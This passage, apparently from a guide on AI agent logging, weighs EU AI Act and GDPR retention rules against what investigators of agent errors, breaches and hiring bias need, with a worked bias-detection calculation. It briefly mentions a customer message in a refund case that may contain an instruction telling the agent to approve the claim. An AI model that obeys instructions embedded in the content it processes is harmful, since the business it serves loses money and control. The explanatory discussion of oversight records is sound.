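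The six-month minimum gives the shop a legal reason to keep the compulsory logs for that long. The shop needs a separate justification to keep them longer or to store extra text. If an applicant asks for deletion after two months, the shop can generally refuse to delete the compulsory logs, but it may have to delete a transcript that it kept only in case it proved useful.

The Act doesn't require a system to record its reasoning, but Article 26 covers logs that the system generates automatically, and the boundary between the two is unclear. An organisation that turns on automatic text recording, which OpenTelemetry leaves off by default, may therefore have to keep that text for six months. It should decide what it needs before turning the recording on.

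Each way of protecting the data can also remove something that a later investigation needs.

| Measure | Example | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits | use the logs only for complaints and errors | the right to use them for a question nobody foresaw |
| Redaction | remove names and addresses before storage | evidence that the agent responded to a name or address |
| Restricted access | let only two investigators read the text | the chance that an engineer notices a fault early |
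| Deletion | erase the text after six months | the ability to examine or rerun an individual case |

Redaction can remove evidence of what went wrong when the sensitive detail is itself the cause. If the screening agent gave lower scores to people with foreign names, removing the names would hide the reason. In the refund case, removing the customer's message would also remove any instruction to approve the claim. The shop could replace names with codes and keep the key separately, so an investigator with permission could restore them. The data would still be personal for anyone with access to the key, so the GDPR would still apply.

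Deletion after exactly six months can be too early. Anthropic found one of its 2026 break-ins six to eight months after it happened. Discrimination can also take longer than six months to show up in the figures. Suppose the shop gets 200 applications a month, 20 of them from people with a long career gap. The agent shortlists 22% of those people and 30% of the others. Six months of logs would contain 120 applicants with a gap and 1,080 without, so the standard error of the difference would be

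√(0.22 × 0.78/120 + 0.30 × 0.70/1,080) ≈ 0.040,

or 4 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 7.9 points, barely less than the observed difference of 8. If the true difference is 8 points, a test on six months of data would detect it only about half the time. Two years of data would halve the margin to about 4 points.

Instead of keeping two years of CVs for this test, the shop could delete the applications after six months and keep only monthly counts of how many people in each group the agent shortlisted. The counts would show the pattern, but the shop could no longer rerun an early case to find the pattern's cause.

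To test for discrimination by ethnicity or health, the shop would need data on those characteristics, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. The 2026 regulation permits companies to process such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough. They must keep other parties from accessing the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect applicants but could prevent an outside auditor from repeating the test.

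For some systems, the EU's AI Office can order a company to keep all the data and documents that the Office considers necessary to check compliance. This power covers most agents that a model developer builds on its own model, including one that screens applicants, but not an agent that the shop builds on another company's model. An order can't recover logs that the company has already erased. The AI Office can fine a company up to five years after an infringement ends, so a company that deletes its logs after six months may also lose evidence that it could use to defend itself.

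### Records of employees' work

An agent's logs also record the people who work with it. The screening agent's log might show when each recruiter started work, how long they spent on a shortlist and how often they overruled the agent. Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. That duty doesn't cover the refund agent, although data protection law and national employment law may require the shop to tell its support staff what the logs contain.

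Whether a system counts as high-risk can depend more on how its logs are used than on what they contain. The European Commission considers a system that tracks parcels to find delivery mistakes to be outside the high-risk employment rules, because any monitoring of workers is incidental. It considers a system high-risk if it scores lawyers on billing hours and response times and uses the scores to allocate work. If the shop used AI to rate its support staff from the refund agent's transcripts and assigned shifts by those ratings, the rating system would probably be high-risk, even though the refund agent is not.

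The shop could limit this risk by letting investigators look up who approved a particular refund, but not letting managers search the logs by employee. That would make it harder to notice a supervisor who approves every claim without reading it. As a compromise, the shop could review a random sample of approvals with the names hidden, and reveal a name only if the approval looks wrong.
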